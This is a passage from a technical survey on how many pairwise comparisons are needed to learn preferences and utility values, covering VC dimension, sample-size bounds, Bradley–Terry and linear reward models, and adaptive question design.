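| Choquet expected utility | Grows exponentially: at least 252 for 10 states and 184,756 for 20 | Yes, but needs very large samples |
| Max–min, two states | 2 | Yes |
| Max–min, three or more states | Infinite | No |

"Learnable" has a precise meaning here. It requires a sample size after which the estimate will, with high probability, predict nearly all new choices, and the same sample size must work for every preference in the class and every full-support distribution of questions. A class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, give the best possible sample size for error-free choices, which is of order

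$$\frac{V + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where V is the VC dimension, ε the allowed share of wrong predictions and δ the allowed probability of failure. An infinite VC dimension does not contradict Theorem 2, which promises eventual convergence for a given distribution of questions but no common sample size.

In reward learning, the developer states the probabilities but the utilities are unknown, which reverses Basu and Echenique's problem. Both problems still involve a weighted sum with unknown weights, so flexibility again grows linearly with the number of weights. For preferences that add up T payoffs with unknown weights, Chase and Prasad report a VC dimension between T − 1 and T + 1. A linear reward model with T features has the same form. Chase and Prasad also show that if the weights follow one of three standard formulas for discounting future payoffs, the VC dimension grows only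 logarithmically in T.

A more flexible class of utility functions makes it easier to explain past choices but harder to predict new ones. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018) point out in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* that without restrictions on shoppers' utility functions, no finite number of purchases allows accurate prediction in general. A neural network that could fit every possible pattern of answers to some list of a million comparisons would have a VC dimension of at least a million.

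### How many comparisons are enough?

If the VC dimension is finite, Theorem 3 gives a sample size. Let η be the largest acceptable distance between the estimated and true preferences, and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The number of comparisons needed is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{r(\eta)^2}.$$

Here r(η) measures how hard it is to tell the true preference from a wrong one. It is the smallest difference between how often the true preference agrees with the person's choices and how often a preference at least η away does, taken over all possible true preferences and all such alternatives. If the true preference agrees with 75% of choices and one at least η away agrees with 74%, then r(η) is at most 0.01. An agreement rate estimated from n choices is typically off by about 1/√n, so detecting a difference of r takes roughly 1/r² choices.

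In the threshold example, a threshold that is off by 0.1 disagrees with the true one on 10% of questions. How much agreement it loses depends on the user's mistakes on those questions:

| User's mistakes | r(0.1) | 1/r² | Typical error after n questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 100 | Proportional to 1/n |
| A quarter of answers, however close the options | 0.05 | 400 | Proportional to 1/n |
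| Logistic, with noise scale 1 on the original 0–3 scale | 0.0075 | 18,000 | Proportional to 1/n^(1/3) |

In the last row, mistakes become more common near the threshold of 1/3. If a guess has chance p of being right, the user takes it with probability σ(3p − 1), which is 57% when p is 0.1 above the threshold and 51% when p is 0.01 above it. The user therefore answers almost at random on the questions that distinguish 1/3 from nearby values.

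The cube root comes from comparing the effect of a small threshold error, h, with chance variation. About nh questions fall between the wrong threshold and the true one, and the user's probability of answering them correctly exceeds one half by an average amount proportional to h. The wrong threshold therefore contradicts about nh² more answers than the true one on average, while chance changes this difference by about √(nh). The two are equal when h is about n^(−1/3). For this user, the average error is about 0.5/n^(1/3), or 0.05 after a thousand questions. Reducing it to 0.005 takes about a million questions, compared with 100 for a user who makes no mistakes.

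The sampling distribution also affects how quickly the estimate converges. Suppose only 1% of the developer's questions have chances between 0.2 and 0.5, and the rest are easier. The distribution still has full support, so the estimate still converges, but about 99 in every 100 answers don't help locate the threshold within that range. Near-ties are therefore necessary, even though each carries little information when noise is high.

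The sample-size bound in Theorem 3 is loose even in simple cases. For the user who errs a quarter of the time, the explicit bound in the proof requires about 29 million questions to estimate B's utility to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, but a direct calculation shows that about 250 are enough. The theorem is more useful for showing what the sample size depends on than for planning an experiment.

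### The expected-utility case

Expected-utility preferences over d outcomes satisfy the conditions if we exclude total indifference. Chambers and colleagues represent each preference by a vector of utilities that sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1. The user's utilities of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.77, −0.15 and −0.62.

These preferences are locally strict. If p is at least as good as p′, we can mix a small amount of some good lottery into p and the same amount of a worse one into p′. The first mixture is then strictly better, and both can be as close to the originals as we like. The class is also closed. The normalised vectors form a sphere, so the limit of any convergent sequence of them also has length 1 and cannot give every outcome the same utility. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so it cannot alternately rise and fall along the line between two tested lotteries.

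The sample size depends on how quickly choices become random as two lotteries approach a tie. Chambers and colleagues assume that the person chooses the better lottery with probability at least

$$\tfrac12 + C\,|EU(p)-EU(p')|^k$$

for some positive constant C. If accuracy stays above some level higher than 50% even for near-ties, k can be 0. With logistic noise, k is 1. When the experimenter draws lotteries uniformly, the number of comparisons needed is at most of order

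$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta^{\,8(d-1)+4k}},$$

where η is the distance between the normalised utility vectors. For three outcomes and logistic noise the exponent is 20, so halving η multiplies the bound by about a million. (They add that this amounts to an error of order n^(−1/d), but inverting the formula gives n^(−1/(8(d−1)+4k)), which shrinks far more slowly.) The supplement extends the bound to people who also have unknown beliefs about s states of the world, and the exponent becomes 8s(d − 1) + 4k.

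These exponents come from the method of proof. The proof uses two small balls of lotteries, with radius proportional to η², such that the two preferences disagree whenever one lottery comes from each ball. It leaves out all other disagreements, of which there are many more. In the running example, an estimate that puts B's utility at b instead of 1/3 misorders a share |b − 1/3|/3 of random pairs of lotteries, so the Bradley–Terry value of 2/3 is wrong about one pair in nine.

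For any number of outcomes, two expected-utility preferences a small distance η apart disagree about a share of pairs proportional to η. On those pairs the differences in expected utility are also of order η, so r(η) is at least of order η^(1+k). Theorem 3 then gives a sample size of order ln(1/δ)/η^(2+2k). With logistic noise, halving η multiplies this bound by 16 instead of a million.

Chambers and colleagues point out that the experimenter can draw lotteries from a small region instead of the whole range, provided the region is convex, compact and has an interior, meaning that the chances of all outcomes can vary independently within it (apart from having to sum to 1). To compare any two lotteries, the experimenter can mix each with the same lottery from inside the region, giving the originals so little weight that both mixtures lie in the region. The independence axiom implies that the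 person ranks the mixtures in the same order as the originals.

But mixing also brings the options closer to a tie. The coin flip between A and C is worth 0.5 more than a sure B on the original scale. If each makes up 10% of a mixture, the difference falls to 0.05. With logistic noise of scale 1, the user then chooses the better option 51% of the time instead of 62%. A developer therefore needs about a hundred times as many answers to tell which one the user prefers.

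A developer who does not want to assume expected utility can use a different class of preferences. For lotteries in which every outcome has a nonzero chance, Theorems 1 and 2 also apply to preferences that satisfy a weak form of transitivity and always favour a lottery with a higher chance of A and a lower chance of C. If the user does follow expected utility, the estimate still converges to the right preference. Theorem 3 gives a convergence rate only if the class has a finite VC dimension.

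### From a preference to a utility function

A fitting procedure can get the user's preference right at every step and still converge to a useless utility function. Scores of 1.03, 1.01 and 1 for A, B and C rank every lottery exactly as the user does, and so do 1.003, 1.001 and 1. If the procedure keeps shrinking the differences in this way, the scores converge to 1, 1 and 1, which represent total indifference. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example where this happens even though the utility vectors always have length 1. Also requiring the utilities to sum to 0, as in the 2017 paper, prevents it.

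Their main theorem instead fixes the ends of the scale. The options pay amounts of money between a minimum, with utility 0, and a maximum, with utility 1, and the person always likes more money at least as much as less. If the estimated preferences converge to the true preference, the estimated utilities converge to the true utilities. The proof uses indifference chances, like the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If the estimated chances for an amount x approached a wrong value, the person would have to be indifferent between x and two gambles with different chances of the maximum, which is impossible.

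For the chatbot, this means fixing C at 0 and A at 1, which requires the developer to know in advance that the user prefers A to C. The theorem also covers several theories, including max–min expected utility, in which people do not assign a single probability to each state of the world. For these theories, it recovers both the utility of money and the rule that combines utilities across states.

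The 2023 paper also bounds the error in the utility function when people make mistakes. For one family of preferences over lists of d quantities, the error is at most of order n^(−1/(4d)) with high probability. The stated bound for a second family is n^(−1/(2d)), but the proof supports only n^(−1/(4d)). This result requires a stronger assumption than the 2017 paper's basic one. The person's accuracy must stay above a fixed level higher than 50% for every pair that is not an exact tie, a condition that logistic noise violates.

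### Finding the estimate

Computing the least-contradicted preference can be very hard. If the choices contain no errors, though, it is easy to find an expected-utility preference that fits them, because each choice is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities and standard software can solve such a system. Zadimoghaddam and Roth give a fast algorithm for shoppers whose utility is a weighted sum of the quantities they buy, also assuming that the shoppers make no mistakes.

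When people make mistakes, there may be no utilities that satisfy all the inequalities, so the aim is to satisfy as many as possible. This problem is NP-hard when the number of outcomes can grow, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. With one unknown utility, a developer can sort the questions by the chance each one offers and count how many answers a utility between each neighbouring pair of chances would contradict. With ten outcomes and a thousand comparisons, the inequalities can divide the possible utilities into about 5 × 10¹⁹ regions, each contradicting a different set of answers.

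Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, does not help either, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the number of contradictions unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The Bradley–Terry loss changes smoothly, and for a table or a linear model any local minimum is also a global one, so developers can minimise it quickly. If people's mistakes follow the pattern it assumes, the loss also allows much better guarantees about the size of the error, as the next section explains.

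## How many comparisons does it take to learn the utility values?

In the running example, a developer asks the user to choose between B ("I don't know") and guesses with randomly drawn chances of being right. If the developer picks the threshold that the fewest answers contradict, estimating B's utility with an average error of 0.005 takes about a million answers. If the developer knows that the user's mistakes follow a logistic model with the same noise scale for every question, they can instead fit the scores by maximum likelihood. The average error after n answers is then approximately 0.64/√n for large n, so about 17,000 answers give the same accuracy.

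A likelihood fit needs fewer comparisons because it uses how often the user gets questions far from the threshold wrong, while those questions hardly affect the least-contradicted estimate. However, the fit converges to the wrong value if the mistakes don't follow the assumed formula.

We can learn utilities from choices only in units of the noise scale s, so most of the results below are about the scaled utilities u/s. The user's scaled utilities for A (a correct answer), B and C (a wrong answer) are 3, 1 and 0 if s = 1, and 1, 1/3 and 0 if s = 3.

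### A finite list of options

Suppose there are d options, and the developer decides in advance which pairs to compare and how often. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how the pattern of comparisons limits the accuracy of the estimated utilities. The results cover the logistic and normal link functions, among others. They require the utilities to sum to zero and assume that each lies within a known distance of zero.

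The pattern enters through the Laplacian matrix L of the comparison graph. For any list of numbers v, one per option,

$$v^{\top} L\, v = \text{the average of } (v_i - v_j)^2 \text{ over the comparisons made}.$$

Let λ₂ be the smallest value of this average among lists that sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1. If λ₂ is small, some errors in the utilities hardly change the difference within any compared pair, so the data barely reveal them. The total squared error of the maximum-likelihood fit satisfies

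$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (\hat u_i - u_i)^2 \ \le\ C\,\frac{s^2\, d}{\lambda_2\, n},$$

where n is the number of comparisons and C depends on the link function and on the range of the utilities relative to s. No method can guarantee a total squared error below the order of s²d²/n, whatever the pattern.

Comparing all pairs equally often reaches this limit up to a constant factor, because λ₂ is then 2/(d − 1). The total squared error is a sum over d options, so the typical squared error for each option is of order s²d/n. A developer with twice as many options therefore needs about twice as many comparisons to estimate each utility as accurately.

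A star, in which one option is compared with each of the others, also reaches the limit. The worst-case total error is larger for a chain, in which each option is compared only with its neighbours. It is at least of order d³/n, because the gap between the two ends is a sum of d − 1 estimated gaps. The error is of the same order when every pair within each of two groups is compared but only one compared pair links the groups.

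When people report each utility difference as a number with normal noise, which is a simpler kind of data than choices, we can calculate the least-squares error exactly. With 100 options, comparing one option with each of the others (a star) takes twice as many reports as comparing all pairs to reach the same total error, and comparing each option only with the next (a chain) takes 34 times as many. Shah and colleagues conjecture that when people make choices instead, the error depends on which pairs are compared in the same way, up to constants.

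Whether the star works depends on the noise model. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies weaker models, including one called noisy sorting, in which the better option wins equally often in every pair. A connected graph is enough to recover the scores from unlimited data under the Bradley–Terry model, but it may not be under noisy sorting. Suppose a user chooses the better option 73% of the time in every pair, and a developer compares A and B only with C. If A and B are both better than C, each wins 73% of its comparisons, and more data will never show which of the two is better.

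### Scores that depend on features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error for linear reward models. The score of an answer y to a prompt x is θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d known features and θ holds their unknown weights. For a language model, the features are usually what remains after removing the last layer. Let z_k be the features of the first answer in comparison k minus those of the second. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

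$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_k z_k^{\top}.$$

Here θ\* is the vector of true weights, n is the number of comparisons, and C depends on bounds on the features and weights. The matrix Σ records the directions in which compared answers differ.

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted log-odds over the training pairs. This is because θ · z_k is the log-odds of choosing the first answer, and the square of the left side is the average of [(θ̂ − θ\*) · z_k]² over those pairs. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds changes a predicted probability of 50% to 52.5%.

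So the guarantee covers the kinds of differences that people were asked about. If compared answers never differ in length, the weight on length could be anything without affecting the left side. (Zhu and colleagues also show that a policy trained on such an estimate can be poor however much data there is, which a later section covers.)

### Why the error shrinks like 1/√n

Chen and Liu prove a bound of this kind, with explicit constants, for choices between lotteries. Fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0, and let θ list the scaled utilities of the others. For comparison k, let p_k list the probability of each of those other outcomes in the first lottery minus its probability in the second. The log-odds of choosing the first lottery are θ · p_k. As before, θ\* is the truth, θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and Σ is the average of p_k p_kᵀ. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ\*. The root-mean-square error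 in log-odds is ‖Δ‖_Σ = √(ΔᵀΣΔ).

The first step concerns the curvature of the log-likelihood ℓ. Its second derivative in the direction Δ is

$$-\sum_k \sigma(\theta\cdot p_k)\,\big[1-\sigma(\theta\cdot p_k)\big]\,(\Delta\cdot p_k)^2 .$$

The factor σ(1 − σ) is 1/4 when the choice is a toss-up and approaches 0 when it is nearly certain. Chen and Liu assume that scaled utilities never exceed a known number c. They then bound the log-odds by 2c in either direction, so this factor is always at least

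$$\omega = \frac{1}{2+2e^{2c}}.$$

The log-likelihood therefore curves downwards at least as fast as a parabola:

$$\ell(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \ell(\theta^*) + \nabla\ell(\theta^*)\cdot\Delta - \frac{\omega n}{2}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 .$$

The estimate maximises the likelihood, so ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ\*), and hence

$$\frac{\omega n}{2}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\ \le\ \nabla\ell(\theta^*)\cdot\Delta .$$

Next comes the size of the gradient at the truth. It equals Σ_k e_k p_k, where e_k is 1 if the person chose the first lottery and 0 otherwise, minus the true probability of that choice. Each e_k averages zero, and the choices are independent, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only like √n. More precisely, with probability at least 1 − δ,

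$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\cdot\Delta\ \le\ \sqrt{n\,T}\;\|\Delta\|_\Sigma, \qquad T = R + 2\sqrt{R\ln(1/\delta)} + 2\ln(1/\delta),$$

where R is the rank of Σ, the number of independent directions that the questions cover.

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ gives

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\ \le\ \frac{2}{\omega}\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}} .$$

At the true utilities, the slope of the log-likelihood is of order √n. The slope changes at a rate of order n, so the maximum must be within a distance of order 1/√n of the true utilities.

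### From log-odds to the utility of each outcome

Individual utilities can be far off even when the error in log-odds is small. Suppose every question offers a choice between a sure B and a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right (A), and the user picks each half the time. The log-odds are θ_A/3 − θ_B, so B's utility is a third of A's, but scaled utilities of 3 for A and 1 for B fit these answers exactly as well as 30 and 10.

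The smallest eigenvalue of Σ, λ_min, converts one kind of error into the other. By definition, ΔᵀΣΔ is at least λ_min times the sum of the squared errors, so

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \Delta_j^2}\ \le\ \frac{\|\Delta\|_\Sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

and the error on any single utility is no larger. If a developer compares A, B and C equally often, λ_min is 1/3. If 99% of comparisons are between A and C and the rest are between A and B, it is 0.0099, and the guarantee needs about 34 times as many comparisons.

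If B never appears, λ_min is 0. Chen and Liu handle this case by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue, but the resulting bound on the error in the utilities is never below c√(N − 1), where N is the number of outcomes. No two lists of permitted utilities can differ by more than that, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them.

### The bound in numbers

With C fixed at 0, the running example has two unknowns, θ_A and θ_B, so R = 2. Let scaled utilities go up to 1, so that the user chooses A over C 73% of the time. For an error of at most 0.1 in log-odds with 95% confidence, T is 12.9 and 1/ω is 16.8, and the bound requires about 1.45 million comparisons.

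The large-sample approximation gives a far smaller number. About 800 to 1,000 comparisons bring the root-mean-square error down to 0.1, and 2,400 to 3,000 keep it below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The lower end of each range applies if every question is close to a tie, and the upper end if every question is as lopsided as A against C.

Small changes to the proof close most of the gap. The largest gain comes from the curvature. The proof allows for log-odds up to 2c, but they cannot exceed c because both lotteries have expected utilities between 0 and c. Replacing ω by 1/(2 + e^c + e^(−c)) therefore divides the requirement by 11. The proof also treats each e_k as ranging from −1 to 1, although its two possible values are exactly 1 apart. Correcting this divides the requirement by 4. Comparing the slopes of the log-likelihood at θ̂ and θ\*, instead of its heights, divides the requirement by another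 4. Together, these changes reduce the requirement to about 8,300 comparisons, roughly three times the large-sample figure.

The choice of 2c matters even more when utilities are further apart. Raising the range from 1 to 3, so that the user chooses A over C 95% of the time, multiplies the original requirement by about 2,300, to 3.4 billion comparisons, and the tightened requirement by 19, to about 160,000. Even if every question were as lopsided as A against C, the large-sample figure would rise only from about 3,000 to 13,000. For large c, all three numbers grow exponentially, with each extra unit of c multiplying them by about 55, 7.4 and 2.7 respectively.

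### Why near-certain choices are uninformative

Some exponential growth in the number of comparisons is unavoidable when options far apart in utility are compared directly. The size of a gap can be estimated only from how often people choose the worse option, and they almost never do when the gap is large. The table uses the large-sample approximation to give the number of comparisons needed to reduce the standard error of a single gap to 10% of its size.

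| Gap, in units of the noise scale | Better option chosen | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

At a gap of 10, people make about one mistake in 22,000 choices, so the developer needs roughly that many comparisons to see one. Small gaps are also hard to measure, because the choices are nearly random and the developer has to distinguish 52.5% from 50%.

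When all the choices agree, no finite gap in utility fits them best, as described earlier. For any number of comparisons, a large enough gap makes such agreement almost certain. Shah and colleagues therefore need to assume a bound on the utilities, and they show that the worst-case error is infinite without one.

The number of comparisons needed depends more on the gaps between the compared options than on the whole range of utilities. Suppose two options are 10 units apart and the developer has three others, evenly spaced between them. A total of about 230 comparisons between neighbours measures the whole gap as accurately as 22,000 direct comparisons of the two original options. This works only if the same noise scale applies to every pair, because the developer adds up gaps measured on different pairs.

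### Ranking without the exponential cost

If the developer needs only the order of the options, large gaps between utilities make the task easier. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, prove a ranking guarantee that does not involve the range of utilities. They assume that independent noise from the same log-concave distribution is added to each option's utility. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal, logistic and Gumbel noise. The developer doesn't need to know the distribution, only an upper bound V on its variance.

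Their aim is an ε-accurate ranking, which may reverse two options only if their utilities differ by less than ε. In each round, the person ranks all k options. The algorithm turns each ranking into pairwise results and counts how often each option beats each other one. If two utilities differ by at least ε, the better option wins with probability at least

$$\frac12 + \frac12 \min\!\left\{\frac23,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{6V}}\right\}.$$

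The algorithm stops once it has estimated every win rate accurately enough to detect such an advantage. For small ε, it needs on the order of V/ε² rankings, ignoring logarithmic factors, and provably no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With three options, Gumbel noise of scale 1, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it stops after at most about 270,000 rankings. This limit is the same whether the best option's utility is 1 unit or 100 units above the worst option's.

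The guarantee doesn't require exponentially many comparisons because it depends only on whether a win rate is above or below 50%. To recover the utility values, the developer must also distinguish a win rate of 99.9% from one of 99.99%.

The dependence on range can also return when people report only their favourite. Alovisetti and colleagues show that the number of rounds then depends on the smallest probability that any option has of coming first, because the developer has to wait for poor options to come first before ordering them. With Gumbel noise, an option's probability of coming first falls exponentially as its utility drops further below the best option's.

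### The whole utility curve

When outcomes are amounts of money, the developer also wants utilities for amounts that never appeared in a question. Chen and Liu join the estimated points with straight lines. If the utility function never rises faster than a rate L, the largest error anywhere on the curve of scaled utilities is at most

$$L\,c\,\mu\ +\ \frac{2}{\omega\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}},$$

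where μ is the widest gap between neighbouring amounts used in the lotteries. Using more amounts reduces the first term but gives the developer more utilities to estimate.

With N evenly spread amounts, they say the total is of order 1/N + √(N/n) and conclude that the error vanishes as long as N grows more slowly than n. This treats λ_min as a constant, but it must shrink as N grows. The squared entries of each p_k add up to at most 2, so the N − 1 eigenvalues of Σ also add up to at most 2, and the smallest is at most 2/(N − 1). The second term is therefore at least of order N/√n, and the bound shrinks to zero only if N grows more slowly than √n.

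The correction affects the proposed questionnaire, which adds one new amount per round and asks roughly one question per amount in each round. After many rounds, the number of questions n is about N²/2, where N is the number of amounts, so N/√n stays roughly constant and the bound never approaches zero. Adding amounts more slowly solves the problem. If λ_min is as large as possible, the best choice is N of order n^(1/4), which gives an error of order n^(−1/4). Halving the error on the whole curve then takes 16 times as many questions, compared with 4 times for a fixed list of amounts.

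### What the simulations test

Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated person with a risk-averse utility function for amounts up to $100,000. In one experiment, the lotteries used 200 different amounts. The table shows the largest error in any scaled utility, averaged over 30 runs.

| Comparisons | λ_min above 0 | λ_min equal to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.407 | 0.481 |
| 500 | 0.254 | 0.361 |
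| 1,000 | 0.154 | 0.236 |

Sets of questions that covered every direction gave smaller errors, as the theory predicts. With about 550 comparisons, they were as accurate as the other sets were with 1,000.

But even the smallest of these errors is large. The simulated person's utilities run from 0 to 1 and the noise scale is 10, so the true scaled utilities run from 0 to 0.1. Estimating every utility as 0 would have given a largest error of 0.1, which is smaller than the fit's largest error after 1,000 comparisons. The simulated person is also much less consistent than real people, choosing the better lottery at most 52.5% of the time.

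The simulations do not test the constants in the bound either. They allow scaled utilities up to c = 100, which makes 1/ω larger than 10⁸⁷. With 1,000 comparisons, the bound on the error exceeds 10⁸⁸.

Another experiment, with 50 amounts and up to 5,000 comparisons, compared estimating the noise scale with fixing it at 1 or 100. The error fell towards zero only when the scale was estimated. The results for the two fixed scales follow from arithmetic. For example, fixing the scale at 1 sets the highest scaled utility to 1 when the true value is 0.1, and no amount of data can remove that error of 0.9.

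### Would ratings need less data?

A choice gives at most one bit of information and a rating can give more, but Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed range of utilities, the error falls at the same rate in n and d for both, and only the constants differ. Suppose people either choose between two options or report the difference in utility as a number, with the same normal noise. When the options are nearly equal, a choice provides 64% as much information about the gap as the number does. When the gap is three standard deviations of the noise, a choice provides only 1.5% as much. A developer who compares close options therefore loses little information, and if people are less noisy when they compare than when they rate, comparisons can give more accurate estimates.

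Ranking several answers at once also leaves the rate unchanged. To train InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback, OpenAI split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method converges at the same rate as a maximum-likelihood fit to whole rankings, but with a larger asymptotic variance.

Even when developers have numerical ratings, they sometimes train on the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this provably helps. The paper assumes that an answer's average rating is the sum of a score that the reward model can represent and a term that depends only on the prompt. This term can be any function of the prompt. For example, raters may be more lenient towards answers to hard questions.

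Suppose a correct answer has a true score of 3 and a wrong answer 0, but raters add 5 points on hard questions. Correct answers then get 3 on easy questions and 8 on hard ones, while wrong answers get 0 on easy questions and 5 on hard ones. If 90% of correct answers are to easy questions and 90% of wrong answers are to hard ones, correct answers average 3.5 and wrong answers 4.5. A model fitted directly to the ratings, with only the type of answer as input, will therefore score wrong answers higher. But on any given question, a correct answer gets 3 points more than a wrong one, so a model fitted to the differences between answers to the same question learns the right gap.

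For a finite set of candidate reward models, Lee and colleagues bound the squared error of both methods. Fitting ratings directly leaves a term in the bound that does not shrink with more data if no candidate can represent the effect of the prompt. Fitting differences removes this term and divides another, which is proportional to the largest possible rating, by the number of answers per prompt.

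For linear models, fitting differences is not always more accurate than fitting the ratings directly. Taking differences still removes the bias from prompts, but if answers to the same prompt have very similar features, the differences contain little information and the estimate becomes noisier. In that case, fitting the ratings directly can be more accurate if the prompt has little effect on them. These results are for observed numbers and don't directly apply to the Bradley–Terry fit to choices. But choices between answers to the same prompt also remove the bias from prompts, because anything that raises the utility of both answers equally cancels out.

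### Neural networks

Zhu and colleagues' bound applies to a language model only if its features stay fixed and training changes just the last layer. InstructGPT's training also changed the layers below. Even training the last layer alone can take a lot of data. If it has 4,096 weights and the compared answers vary in all those directions, reaching a typical error of 0.1 in log-odds takes at least 1.6 million comparisons, according to the large-sample approximation. Fewer would be enough if the answers varied mainly in a few directions, or if the fit included a well-chosen penalty on the weights.

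Pukdee and colleagues give a bound that also covers neural networks. It applies to any family of score functions with bounded values. With high probability, the average squared error in score differences on test pairs is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\mathcal{R}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

with constants that depend on the bound on the scores. Here λ is the connectivity described earlier, which plays the role of the smallest eigenvalue. The quantity 𝓡, the Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the family's score differences can match random labels on the training pairs.

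This generality makes the guarantee weaker. The bound on the squared error falls at best like 1/√n, compared with 1/n for a linear model, so halving the bound on the typical error takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of 4. If the network can fit random labels on all its training pairs, 𝓡 does not shrink and the bound is useless.

The theorem also assumes that the true score function belongs to the family and that training finds the scores with the lowest possible loss. An appendix treats the case where the true function is outside the family. Gradient descent may not find the lowest-loss scores for a neural network, so the theorem does not establish how many comparisons a developer needs when training every layer of a large reward model. In the experiments described earlier, Pukdee and colleagues trained only two-layer networks on the artificial data and, on the real data, a linear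 layer on top of a fixed language model.

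## Does it help to choose which comparisons to ask?

A developer who chooses each question based on earlier answers sometimes needs far fewer questions. Suppose the user in the running example never makes a mistake, and the developer wants to find the utility of B ("I don't know") on a scale where C (a wrong answer) is 0 and A (a correct answer) is 1. The developer first asks the user to choose between B and a guess with a 50% chance of being right. Each later question sets that chance at the midpoint of the remaining interval, so each answer halves the interval. After ten questions the interval runs from 0.3330 to 0.3340, which locates B's utility of 1/3 to within 0.001. If the chances are drawn at random instead, it takes about 2,000 questions to get an interval that short.

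Ge and colleagues study how far this advantage extends. They assume that an option's utility is a weighted sum of m known features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Lotteries over A, B and C fit this description if C has utility 0. The features are then the chances of A and B, and the user's weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Ge and colleagues measure success at predicting new choices and at recovering the weights separately, and find that the two goals differ greatly in difficulty.

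### What random pairs can teach

Predicting preferences is easy if the user makes no mistakes. Let z be the difference between the features of the two options. The user prefers the first option if w · z is positive, so each answer shows on which side of a plane z lies. As with other classes of finite VC dimension, on the order of (m + ln(1/δ))/ε comparisons are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, correct predictions for all but a share ε of new pairs, whatever distribution the pairs come from.

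This guarantee fails when the user's answers are noisy. Ge and colleagues prove that no efficient method works for every distribution of pairs if the user's accuracy falls smoothly to 50% as two options approach a tie, as it does with logistic or normal noise. Their proof uses a distribution that produces the same nearly tied pair every time. The developer must work out which option is better from answers that are barely more accurate than chance, and a wrong conclusion gives an error rate of 100%. They conclude that the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially in 1/ε. Their argument supports a stronger conclusion. Because the pair can be arbitrarily close to a tie, no finite number of comparisons is enough for every distribution.

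This is less serious than it sounds, because the error rate counts a mistake about a near-tie as heavily as any other. Suppose two answers differ in utility by 0.004 on the scale where A is worth 3, and the noise is logistic with scale 1. The user picks the better answer 50.1% of the time, so the developer needs about 680,000 choices for the majority to be right with 95% confidence. But if the developer gives up and picks the wrong answer, the user loses only 0.004 in utility. If the developer asks about one pair n times and goes with the majority, the expected loss of utility is at most about 0.34/√n for large n, however close the pair is. After 1,000 choices, this bound is about 0.01.

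The same reasoning applies to many pairs at once. If a model ranks two options wrongly, its estimate of their difference in utility must be off by at least the true difference. The utility lost is therefore no larger than the estimation error, which Zhu and colleagues' bound limits on average over the training pairs. This argument for tolerating errors on near-ties assumes that the noise is the same for every pair. If some pairs are harder to judge than others, the choice rate can be close to 50% even when the difference in utility is large.

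Prediction becomes efficient again, even by the strict measure, if near-ties are rare. Ge and colleagues show this for "well-behaved" distributions, in which pairs are not concentrated anywhere and extreme feature values are exponentially rare. Their printed bound on the share of pairs whose utilities differ by less than h does not shrink to zero as h does, but the same assumptions imply that this share is at most proportional to h, up to logarithmic factors. Known algorithms for learning a plane from noisy labels then need a number of comparisons polynomial in m and 1/ε.

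Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose that in every pair, one lottery has a higher chance of both A and B than the other. Every user who likes A and B better than C chooses that lottery, whether their weights are 0.75 and 0.25 or the reverse, so the developer can predict every answer without learning anything about the weights.

A user who makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than a perfect one. Suppose the developer only compares A with C and B with C. Without noise, the user always rejects C, so the answers don't distinguish A from B. With logistic noise of scale 1, the user picks A over C 95% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The log-odds are 3 and 1, so A's utility is three times B's if C's utility is set to zero. Ge and colleagues extend Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the logistic link to a wider class of known links.

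However, the extra information comes from assuming a known link and a common noise scale. If the noise scale differs between pairs, the recovered weights can be wrong, like the fitted scores in the earlier example.

### Cutting down the possible weights

A developer who can construct the questions needs no such formula when the answers contain no errors. Ge and colleagues' algorithm keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far and repeats four steps:

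1. Pick one direction in which the remaining weights still vary, and find the plane that cuts the remaining range in half.
2. Construct two options that would be exactly tied for a user whose weights lay on that plane.
3. Ask which option the user prefers, and discard the half that the answer rules out.
4. When the range in this direction is short enough, move on to the next direction.

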